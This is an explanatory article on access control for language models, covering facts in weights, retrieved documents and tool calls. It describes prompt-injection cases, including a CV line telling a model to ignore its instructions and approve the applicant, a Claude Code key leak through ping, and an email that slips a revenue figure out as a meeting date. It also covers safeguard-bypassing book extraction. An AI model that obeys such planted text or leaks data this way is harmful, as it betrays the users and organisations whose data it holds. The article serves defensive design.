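# Access control for language models: knowledge in the weights, documents in the context and actions through tools

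## What access control requires, and what a language model changes

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or use the information and services in a computer system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial for engineers by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out much of its vocabulary. One of its examples is an airline. A reservation agent may book or cancel a seat for a passenger whose name the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to a manager.

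People now use language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to access records of this kind. Companies use them to answer questions from internal documents, sort email and operate other software. Older methods of access control rely on protected information staying in an identifiable place until someone with permission asks for it. These methods are hard to apply to language models, mostly because a model takes in information from several places and produces new text.

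### Principals, permissions and roles

A principal is a person, a service, or a program acting for someone, that can be given permissions. A resource is the thing being protected, such as a file, a database record or a bank account. An operation is what the principal wants to do with the resource, such as read it, change it or send it elsewhere. A permission allows a particular principal to perform a particular operation on a particular resource. For example, it might allow a boarding agent to print the passenger list for tonight's flight to Lisbon. Before applying a permission, the system must establish who is asking, usually with a password or a cryptographic key. This step is called authentication.

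The most direct way to record permissions is an access control list (ACL), which names the principals that may use a resource. The system keeps the list with the resource and checks it at each request. An alternative is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket. A principal holds the ticket and presents it to prove its right to use the object named on it.

Lists become hard to maintain once an organisation has thousands of employees, because administrators must keep entries for each of them. Role-based access control grants permissions by job title instead. In the model described in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, by Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign users to the appropriate roles, and users have no discretionary access. When a boarding agent moves to the reservation desk, the administrator changes one role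 assignment instead of editing individual lists. Ferraiolo and Kuhn formalised the model in 1992, and it became a US national standard in 2004. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under it, according to an analysis cited in *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of the US standards institute NIST.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight principles for building protection systems, two of which recur throughout the literature on language models. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

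Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The system must reliably identify the source of each request, and it cannot simply rely on an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its door who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. Engineers now call the guard a reference monitor.

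Saltzer and Schroeder's account of access control assumes that information is divided into separate partitions. Everything within a partition gets the same protection, as a single combination protects all the diamonds in a vault. A guard can control access to an item only if the item belongs to a particular partition.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The output depends on the model's weights and on the text in its context, some of which may come from tools.

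The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. They stay fixed while the model is in use, and normally the same weights serve every user. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state because training stored it in the weights. Each fact is stored across a great many weights, which also contribute to other facts, so it has no file name or address of its own.

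The context is the text that an application assembles for one request. It typically contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the earlier messages of the conversation. Many applications also add documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages relevant to the question and copies them into the context before the model starts its answer. An airline's assistant can therefore answer a question about a baggage rule that changed yesterday, after the model's training ended. The passage does not change the model's weights, so the application must supply it again for any later request that needs it.

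A tool call lets the model's output have an effect outside the conversation. The model produces a short structured text with the name of a tool and the values to use, for example an email tool with a recipient and a message. Other software reads this text and carries out the operation. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that LangChain, a widely used framework for building such systems, looks up the tool by name, in common cases checks that the values have the right form, and runs it. The result goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this cycle in pursuit of a goal is an agent. The model never opens a file or moves money itself, which matters for security because ordinary code can intervene between the request and its execution.

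### An answer carries no record of its sources

A file server receives a request for a named file, checks the access control list, and either returns the file or refuses. The returned file is still the same file, so the next program to handle it can check the same list and apply the same rule.

A language model generates new text that can combine several sources. Suppose the context for a manager's question holds a salary table, a budget memo and last year's staff survey. The answer may combine a figure from the table, a reason from the memo and general knowledge from the weights, with no record of which part came from where. The model can add citations, but it generates those too, so they may be wrong unless the application verifies them. An answer can also disclose what a document says without quoting it. For example, "There is little room for raises this year" gives away the main point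 of the budget memo without repeating any of its lines.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, describes separating information from different sources after it has passed through a model as an unsolved research problem. Least privilege is also hard to apply inside a model. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually offer a model through a single access point for all users and requests, and that it is unclear what "access" should mean inside the model. With a single access point, the reservation agent and the boarding agent query the same weights.

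### Prompt injection

The mixing affects instructions as well as facts. Prompt injection is text in a model's input, written by someone without authority, that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against a list of requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without an account on the recruiter's system, because the system itself passes the CV's text to the model. Security researchers call this variant indirect prompt injection.

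David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Engineers can prevent this by sending the application's command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from everything in its context as one sequence. He therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

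Developers mark the parts of the context with special tokens that show where the user's message or a tool's result begins, and training teaches the model to give these parts different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much these markers affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from that activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the scores more than its markers did. Passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85% as "the model's own reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when markers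 labelled the entire conversation as the user's words.

That conversation ran on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models when text in a user's style was labelled as coming from a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

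Other researchers have measured how often injections work against deployed models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers seldom have, but they also had to keep the attack out of the final answer. Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average according to a model acting as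 judge, and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. The attacks and models differ too much between these tests for the figures to show a trend.

A permission check that failed at even the lowest of these rates, 0.5%, would be considered broken. Successes in the competition grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so an attacker with a 0.5% success rate who sends two hundred emails can expect one to work.

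### The confused deputy

The harm an injection can do depends on the surrounding system's permissions. This pattern is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described it in 1988 with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

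The operating system checked this access correctly by its own rules, but it checked the compiler's authority even though the request had come from the user. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the licence and the user who had started it, and no way to state which one a particular write relied on. A program with legitimate authority is a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf.

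Hardy found problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could not reject every file in SYSX, since some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to BILL would have no ticket to give.

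An agent with access to someone's mailbox is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the owner's authority to read and send mail, and it also reads messages from strangers. The problem is harder to fix in a language model because the model cannot reliably identify whose instruction it is following. In Hardy's case, it was always clear which file name had come from the user, and the compiler lacked only a way to act on the difference. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises engineers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more power over the mailbox than the stranger has.

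The rule is severe because agents are useful partly for what they learn as they work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish between information that influences what an agent does and permission for it to do more. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither gains the authority to approve a further disclosure by doing so.

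### Gates and flow rules

A gate controls whether a principal may read information or perform an operation, while a flow rule controls where the information may go afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called the use of flow rules "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who shows income records to an adviser and wants to prevent the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. A gate can't prevent this because the adviser is allowed to read the records. Few computer systems enforced flow rules in 1975. One that did, ADEPT, labelled a program's output with the highest classification of anything the program had read. This was an early form of the labels that some designers now attach to a model's inputs.

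Once an agent has permission to read data, it can pass that data on in several ways. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a client. The assistant needs one permission to read the records, and separate permissions to disclose them to an outside service for processing, share the draft with the reviewer and deliver the report to the client.

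An attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how data can leak when a system checks individual actions but doesn't control where data goes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file on the developer's machine. The agent then ran `ping`, a harmless-looking command that tests whether another computer responds, with the keys written into the address. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was exempt. Removing the exemption would close only this route. A flow rule would have addressed the general case by forbidding the contents of the settings file to leave the machine by any command.

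*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns of the danger when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. A flow rule is urgent for such agents, and many useful agents meet all three conditions. The location of the protected fact, whether in the weights, in the context or behind a tool, determines where the system can check access and what a flow rule would have to track.

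## The same fact in three places

Suppose that Project X earned a company $7 million last year, and that Alice is allowed to know the figure but Bob is not. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) use the same characters and figure in *Position* to argue that office assistants must check the permissions of everyone involved in a conversation. The figure might be in a model trained on the company's reports, in a document that an assistant can search, or in a finance system that the assistant reaches through a tool. Alice gets the same answer in each case, but to keep it from Bob, the company has to protect a different object at a different moment.

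### In the weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on internal reports, including a budget review that gives Project X's revenue. The review's access control list names Alice but not Bob. After fine-tuning, the model can state the revenue figure with no document in its context, so the figure has become parametric knowledge.

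The list has nothing to attach to in the new weights. Ideally, an administrator would find the weights that hold the figure and reserve them for Alice, but those weights may depend on how the question is asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found this for simple facts, such as a country's official language. For each fact and each form of question, they picked out a small set of the model's components. In a representative test, switching off the set for one form cut accuracy on that form by 29% to 89%, but cut accuracy on the same fact in another form by at most 8%. An administrator who blocked the components behind "What did Project X earn?" might not stop the model from answering a multiple-choice question about it.

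A model processes its input in a series of layers, and facts are spread across these too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that could complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Most facts needed several layers, and for most of them a second set of layers could also produce the answer. Neither study found anything like a database record with its own address, but both used public facts, and a model may store a figure from one company report differently.

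The company can therefore set permissions only on the fine-tuned model as a whole, unless its developers trained separate parts for separate groups of users. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every sensitive document in its training set. Under this rule, Bob can't use the model at all, even for help with reports he may read. The company can apply the rule when it selects the training documents and again when someone asks for access to the model. If Bob does get access, no later step checks his questions against the budget review's access list. Anyone who can query the model may receive the figure, exactly or in paraphrase.

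If the figure appears in an answer, tracing it to the budget review is difficult. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call finding the training data that most influenced an output a fundamental open problem. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested an easier version, in which the auditor already has all the candidate documents. They trained nine small open models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, asked the models questions about the articles, and used several methods to rank the articles by how well each supported the reply. The best method put a correct source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, averaged over plain questions and four kinds of disguised ones, compared with 37.3% for the strongest ordinary search method.

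If Alice changes jobs, the company can easily revoke her access to the model. Removing the figure while keeping the model in use is much harder. Repeating the fine-tuning without the budget review would work, but every such decision would require another training run. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the existing weights to make the model forget chosen material. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that brief further training often brought the forgotten material back. Training on that same material restored it fastest, but unrelated text also worked. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten personal details without any retraining, by examining the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens.

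Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for a result roughly indistinguishable from retraining without the data, and use words such as "suppression" for other results. The distinction matters for access control because suppression may be enough to stop Bob, who cannot retrain the model through a chat window, but a contractor with a copy of the weights could undo it.

### In a document

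Suppose instead that the company leaves the figure in the budget review and adds the review to the assistant's search index. When Alice asks about Project X, the figure reaches the model as external context. The review keeps its access control list, and the application can check it at every request, before the model reads anything.

A pair of formulas in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, shows where this check fits. For a question $q$, a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $a$ from its parametric knowledge with probability

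$$P_{\theta}(a \mid q)$$

With retrieval from a collection of documents $D$, the probability becomes

$$\sum_{d \in D} P_{\theta}(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, D)$$

Here $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the probability that the search selects document $d$. If the system removes the budget review from Bob's search, $P_{\text{ret}}$ is zero for the review and its term disappears from the sum. The first formula has no such term. The weights $\theta$ also appear in the second formula, so if they hold the figure too, Bob may receive it even if the system filters every document correctly.

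The fact reaches everyone who reads the answer, and they may not be the people who asked. In an attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant reads a document she is allowed to read and drafts an email suggesting 7 May. The date looks ordinary to Alice, so she sends the email, and Bob learns that the revenue is 7 million. The access check correctly established that Alice could read the document, but it didn't check whether Bob could. Bhatt and colleagues would have the system either require every participant to have permission to read the retrieved text or ask Alice for her consent.

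The application can log which documents it supplied, which makes tracing easier than it is for the weights. But the log only shows what was available to the model, which may have answered from its parametric knowledge instead. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two sources with a practical test, which counts a fact as known if the model reproduces it consistently. A model that keeps giving the right revenue when the review is absent must have the figure from somewhere else. If both sources contain the figure, the test can't show which one a particular answer came from.

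An auditor could ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines how four open models produce their reply. The researchers asked for the capital of France, for example, alongside either a document that named Paris or an irrelevant one. The models answered "Paris" both times, but credited the document in the first case and their own knowledge in the second. The researchers then altered the models' cache, which stores the internal results of processing earlier text. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache after the answer never changed the reported source. The reported source changed every time they replaced the part for the question and answer with that part from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document.

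The models therefore based their reports on something left over from producing the answer. This might be a trace of which source they had used, or only of whether a relevant document had been present. The experiments do not distinguish between the two. Afendulev and colleagues did not establish that such reports are generally accurate, so the reports cannot replace the application's log.

Revoking access is simple by comparison. The company takes Alice off the review's access list, and the search leaves the review out of her next request if the index has the current list. Passages already in an open conversation stay there until the application removes them, and answers Alice has already sent cannot be recalled.

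### Behind a tool

In the third arrangement, the figure stays in the finance system, and the model requests it by calling a revenue tool with "Project X" as the argument. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send, transform, retrieve or act on information, so looking up the revenue and paying an invoice are both tool invocations, though their consequences differ.

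With tools, a permission can attach to an operation together with its arguments. Alice might be allowed to read Project X's revenue but not change it, and have no access to Project Y. The software that runs the tool can check these permissions just before each call executes. It must also check them for the right person. If the finance system checks only the assistant's own account, which can read everything, Bob can get the figure by asking the assistant, just as Hardy's user reached the billing file through the compiler. Surapani and colleagues ask whether the correct principal has authorised the specific action within the intended scope, which the agent's valid credential does not establish.

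The finance system can record who made each call, the arguments they used, and the result. If permissions change, it can refuse the next call, but it cannot take back a figure it has already returned. Reversing a completed payment requires a separate transaction.

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | In the weights | In a document | Behind a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What can carry a permission** | The whole fine-tuned model, or a part trained separately | The document, or a passage with the same list | An operation with its arguments |
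| **When a check can happen** | When the company selects training texts and when it grants access to the model | At each request, before the text enters the context | At each call, before the software carries it out |
| **Who can receive the fact** | Anyone who can query the model | Anyone who reads an answer built from the document | Anyone who reads the result or an answer built from it |
| **Whether the source is traceable** | Only by estimate | A log shows which documents the model had, but not which it used | A log shows the call and its result, but not how the model used them |
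| **How to revoke access** | Close a user's access to the model; to remove the fact itself, retrain, or unlearn with uncertain results | Change the list, with effect from the next request | Change the permission, with effect from the next call |

### One rule for all three

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, express the three cases in one formula. Their aim is to train a model to write out a permission check before it answers, but the formula is useful without the training. The model's input consists of a user's question $Q$, external context $E$ and the available tools $G$. Each of these has a set of permission labels, written $C_q$, $C_e$ and $C_g$. The user holds another set, $C_u$. A request requires all the labels of its parts:

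$$C_{\text{req}} = C_q \cup C_e \cup C_g$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ should then produce its output $Y$ as follows:

$$
\pi_\theta(Y \mid Q,E,G,C)=
\begin{cases}
\pi_\theta(Y \mid Q,E,G) & \text{if } C_{\text{req}} \subseteq C_u \\
\delta_{\text{rej}}(Y) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The first line is the model's normal answer, which the user gets if their labels $C_u$ include every required label. Otherwise, the user gets the second line, a refusal. Suppose Alice holds the label "Project X finance" and Bob does not. The label belongs in $C_q$ if the figure is in the weights, in $C_e$ if it is in a retrieved document and in $C_g$ if it is behind the finance tool. In every case the label is also in $C_{\text{req}}$, so Alice gets an answer and Bob gets a refusal.

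The labels come from different places, although the formula treats them alike. Documents and tools are separate objects, so administrators can label the budget review when they file it and the finance tool when they install it. Ordinary software can then compare $C_e$ and $C_g$ with $C_u$ without interpreting the question. The weights contain no separate object to label, so the system has to infer $C_q$ from the question by working out which protected knowledge an answer would draw on. Li, Liu and colleagues train a model for this case to begin by writing out what the question is about.

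In one version of the experiments, a separate, smaller model predicts the label from the question. On a test with three subject labels (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity), this extra model lowered accuracy for authorised users by at most 2.5 percentage points. On a test with 57 subjects, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 14 points on all three language models. The drop was probably larger because more labels leave more room for mistakes, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

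School subjects are also easier to recognise than a company's secrets. Bob might ask whether Project X alone could pay for a new office, or ask for a draft press release about the company's year. Neither request mentions revenue, and the required label depends on what the model would put in its answer.

The formula has limits even when every label is correct. If a search returns four documents and Bob may read three of them, $C_{\text{req}}$ contains a label he lacks, so he gets a refusal. A system that filtered the documents first would drop the fourth and answer from the rest. The formula also checks only the labels of the person who asks. When Alice requests a reply to Bob, her labels cover the budget review, so the formula permits the draft that suggests 7 May. Following the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose would require limiting $C_u$ to the labels that Alice and Bob both hold.

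### Cases on the boundary

A fact can pass from one case to another within a single request. When an assistant searches Alice's mailbox, the search is a tool invocation, and the emails it returns become external context. Surapani and colleagues describe such systems with two graphs, one showing who has passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it may go. The mailbox appears in both because it needs protection and is also a source of text that strangers wrote. The system should check whether Alice may run the search, and then whether each result may enter the context. Search terms can also disclose a fact. If the assistant types the revenue figure into a public web search to look for press coverage, the figure has left the company before any result comes back.

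Some assistants save notes from earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to later requests. Developers call this memory. The notes are stored as text rather than in the weights, and they count as external context when the assistant uses them, so they can carry permissions. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proposes labeling each note with its audience, the people present when the assistant recorded it. The note may enter a later conversation only if everyone now present belongs to that audience. If Alice mentions the revenue to her assistant in private, the assistant can recall it when she is alone but not after Bob joins. When several notes are combined into an indivisible summary, its audience includes only the people who belong to the audience of every note. Alice can explicitly extend the audience of a particular note.

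Liu tested this on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. A search by relevance alone put forbidden notes into 82% of the contexts it assembled, while the systems with the audience check put them into none. The design guarantees this as long as the software identifies everyone correctly and no route bypasses the check. Less predictably, the systems with the check also found 30 percentage points more of the relevant notes that the audience was allowed to see, because forbidden notes no longer took up places among the five that each search selected. When Alice withdraws a permission, the change applies from the next call to the model.

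The system prompt, the developer's standing text at the start of the context, is external context too. If it contains the revenue figure, every user whose requests include that prompt may be able to extract it. The application could enforce Bob's restriction by loading a prompt without the figure for him, whereas adding the line "do not tell Bob" works only if the model obeys it. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to permission rules in system prompts and adds that prompt injection can defeat them.

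In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how often models obey such lines when the protected object is a tool. Models chose unauthorised tools that were visible in the context in 48% to 68% of adversarial scenarios, even when explicitly told not to. A false claim of rank, such as "I'm the CFO", raised the rate to as much as 96%. Listing exactly which tools the model was allowed to use reduced violations to 4% at best. Removing the unauthorised tools from the list before the model saw it reduced them to zero.

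A fact can move from the context into the weights through chat logs. Suppose Alice pastes the budget review into a private chat, and months later the company fine-tunes a new model on saved conversations. During the chat, the application could check permissions at every request. After training, the budget figure is stored in the weights, and deleting the chat does not remove it from the model. If the rule for fine-tuning documents also applies to conversations, only people allowed to read Alice's chat may use the new model. Since only Alice may read her private chat, in practice the company would have to leave it out of the training set.

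Cutting only the sentence with the figure may not be enough. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model still recalled many facts in Persian after the researchers removed every Persian training sentence that named both halves of the fact. They suspect that the model picked up the connection from the rest of the document. Removing text about the subject more broadly lowered recall, while removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. The rest of Alice's chat might likewise mention the project's profit and profit margin, from which anyone could work out the revenue.

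By this point the company has the same figure in its finance system, in the budget review and in the new model's weights. If the company removes Bob from the review's access list, the search stops returning the review to him. The finance tool needs its own check to block his call. Neither measure changes what he can get from the new model.

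## How protected information leaves the weights

Bob cannot open the weights and read Project X's revenue, but he can ask the model questions. What he learns depends on what training did with the budget review. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, write the usual goal of fine-tuning as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

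Each $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is the text the model should produce for it, and $L$ measures the error in the model's output $f_\theta(x_i)$. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average error over all $N$ examples. The budget review and the staff handbook each contribute terms to the sum, and all of these terms adjust the same weights. The formula has no term for an access control list, so training treats a text that only Alice may read the same as one that everybody may read. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as flattening the company's data silos.

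A model trained on restricted documents can leak information about them in four ways. It may repeat a text word for word, or give its content in other words. Its responses may reveal that a particular record was in the training data. The documents may also shape its general behaviour, such as the advice it gives, even if no answer quotes them. Researchers have measured word-for-word copying most closely, partly because it matters in copyright lawsuits against AI companies.

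### Word-for-word copying

Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that a language model could output parts of its training data verbatim. Researchers now distinguish memorisation, where the weights store a text in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output it. A model may have memorised texts that nobody has yet extracted.

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of that exact continuation for a passage $z$:

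$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

A passage counted as extractable if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. This threshold is demanding because the token probabilities multiply, so a model reaches it only if it gives each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public, and found that memorisation varies greatly from book to book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Yet it had memorised practically all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, while less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* was extractable. As a control,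 they tested books that came out after Llama's training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so chance matches can't explain the results. A company could likewise measure a low average for its fine-tuned model even if the model can recite one of its reports in full.

Commercial systems add safeguards against such copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. The settings differed between systems, so the figures are not a ranking. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less.

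Famous books appear many times in training data, whereas a budget review may appear once. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition affects what a model reveals. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. They then gave each model the words that had preceded an address or number and checked whether it supplied that address or number. With ten copies, Llama-3.2-1B supplied 64% of the values, while Gemma-3-1B supplied almost none. With fifty copies, Gemma-3-1B supplied 62%. In a further experiment, they tested Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values as they added copies. The model supplied none after one copy, 36% after five and 98% after fifty.

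Important company facts tend to appear in many documents. Project X's revenue might be in the budget review, a slide deck, the minutes of three meetings and a dozen emails. Deleting duplicate documents would not remove these repetitions, since the text around the figure is different in each one.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied details that a model picks up incidentally. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and legal conversations in which the assistant helped invented people with tasks such as writing to a doctor. Given only a person's name and fifty guesses, their method recovered 15.9% of email addresses from the medical model. It recovered 7.9% from the model before fine-tuning, because addresses often resemble names. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 8 percentage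 points. Birth dates are harder to guess, and the method recovered only 0.2% of them.

Larger models leaked more. When the attacker also had a short summary of the person's symptoms and only five guesses, fine-tuning raised email recovery by 4.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in a 14-billion-parameter one. The method uses the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

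### Paraphrase

Tests for exact copying can miss the leak that matters to the company, because Bob needs the revenue figure, not the review's exact wording. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated texts with the open model OLMo 2 13B and searched for the closest match to each in its fine-tuning data. They found almost no copying when they compared the texts character by character, but at least ten times as much when they compared meaning using numerical representations called embeddings. In one pair, the maths problem and solution were the same but the wrong multiple-choice options differed. The character comparison scored their similarity at 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a copy, while the embedding comparison gave 0.99.

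Embeddings have the opposite weakness when the secret is a number. Two sentences that give different revenues for Project X would probably score as near matches, although only one discloses the true figure. A company testing its own model would have to check whether the output contains the protected fact.

### Evidence that a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. The result can be sensitive even if the model never outputs the text. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its disciplinary files, and Bob has a copy of a letter about a colleague. If he can establish that the letter was in the training data, he learns that the colleague has a disciplinary file. To run the test, he needs the letter or a good guess at its wording.

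Noor and colleagues measured how often such a test gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to a comparable text from outside it. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. In their main experiments, the test did so 51% to 74% of the time on models with ordinary fine-tuning, and in separate runs with settings chosen for each model it sometimes exceeded 96%. But the same scores were almost useless for predicting which addresses and phone numbers the model would output, where they achieved 54%. A company therefore has to test for the two leaks separately.

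### Behaviour shaped by restricted documents

Suppose a company's lawyers settle most supplier disputes for about 60% of the claim, and the company trains a model on the confidential settlement files. Bob describes an invented dispute and asks what to offer, and the model suggests 60%. After a few more invented disputes, he could work out the policy without seeing a sentence from any file.

Bhatt and colleagues include internal policies and strategic plans in the information that fine-tuning can expose, but they do not measure how often this happens. The nearest evidence is an experiment cited by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. A narrow set of documents can therefore change a model's behaviour widely. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not test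 whether an outsider could infer a confidential policy from the model's behaviour.

### Cleaning the data and filtering the answers

Before training, a company might run scrubbing software that replaces names, addresses and similar identifiers in the documents with placeholders. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with Presidio, a widely used tool from Microsoft. It missed nearly half of the locations and labeled some medication quantities as birth dates. The model trained on the scrubbed text also learned to write placeholders. When a medical task required personal details that the user had supplied, only 64% of its replies were free of placeholders, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original data.

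Better software would fix some of these errors, but even a scrubber that recognised every name and address would leave Project X's revenue in place, because it is not an identifier. The company could also remove all financial figures, but that would remove much of what Alice wanted the model to learn.

An output filter checks the answer after the model has written it. It can block card numbers or long passages from a known document, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that it cannot detect whether an answer draws on training data that the user isn't allowed to read. The figure "7 million", for example, might come from the budget review, from a public source or from Bob's own question. The filter may also miss an answer that gives Project X's earnings as "slightly more than last year's advertising budget".

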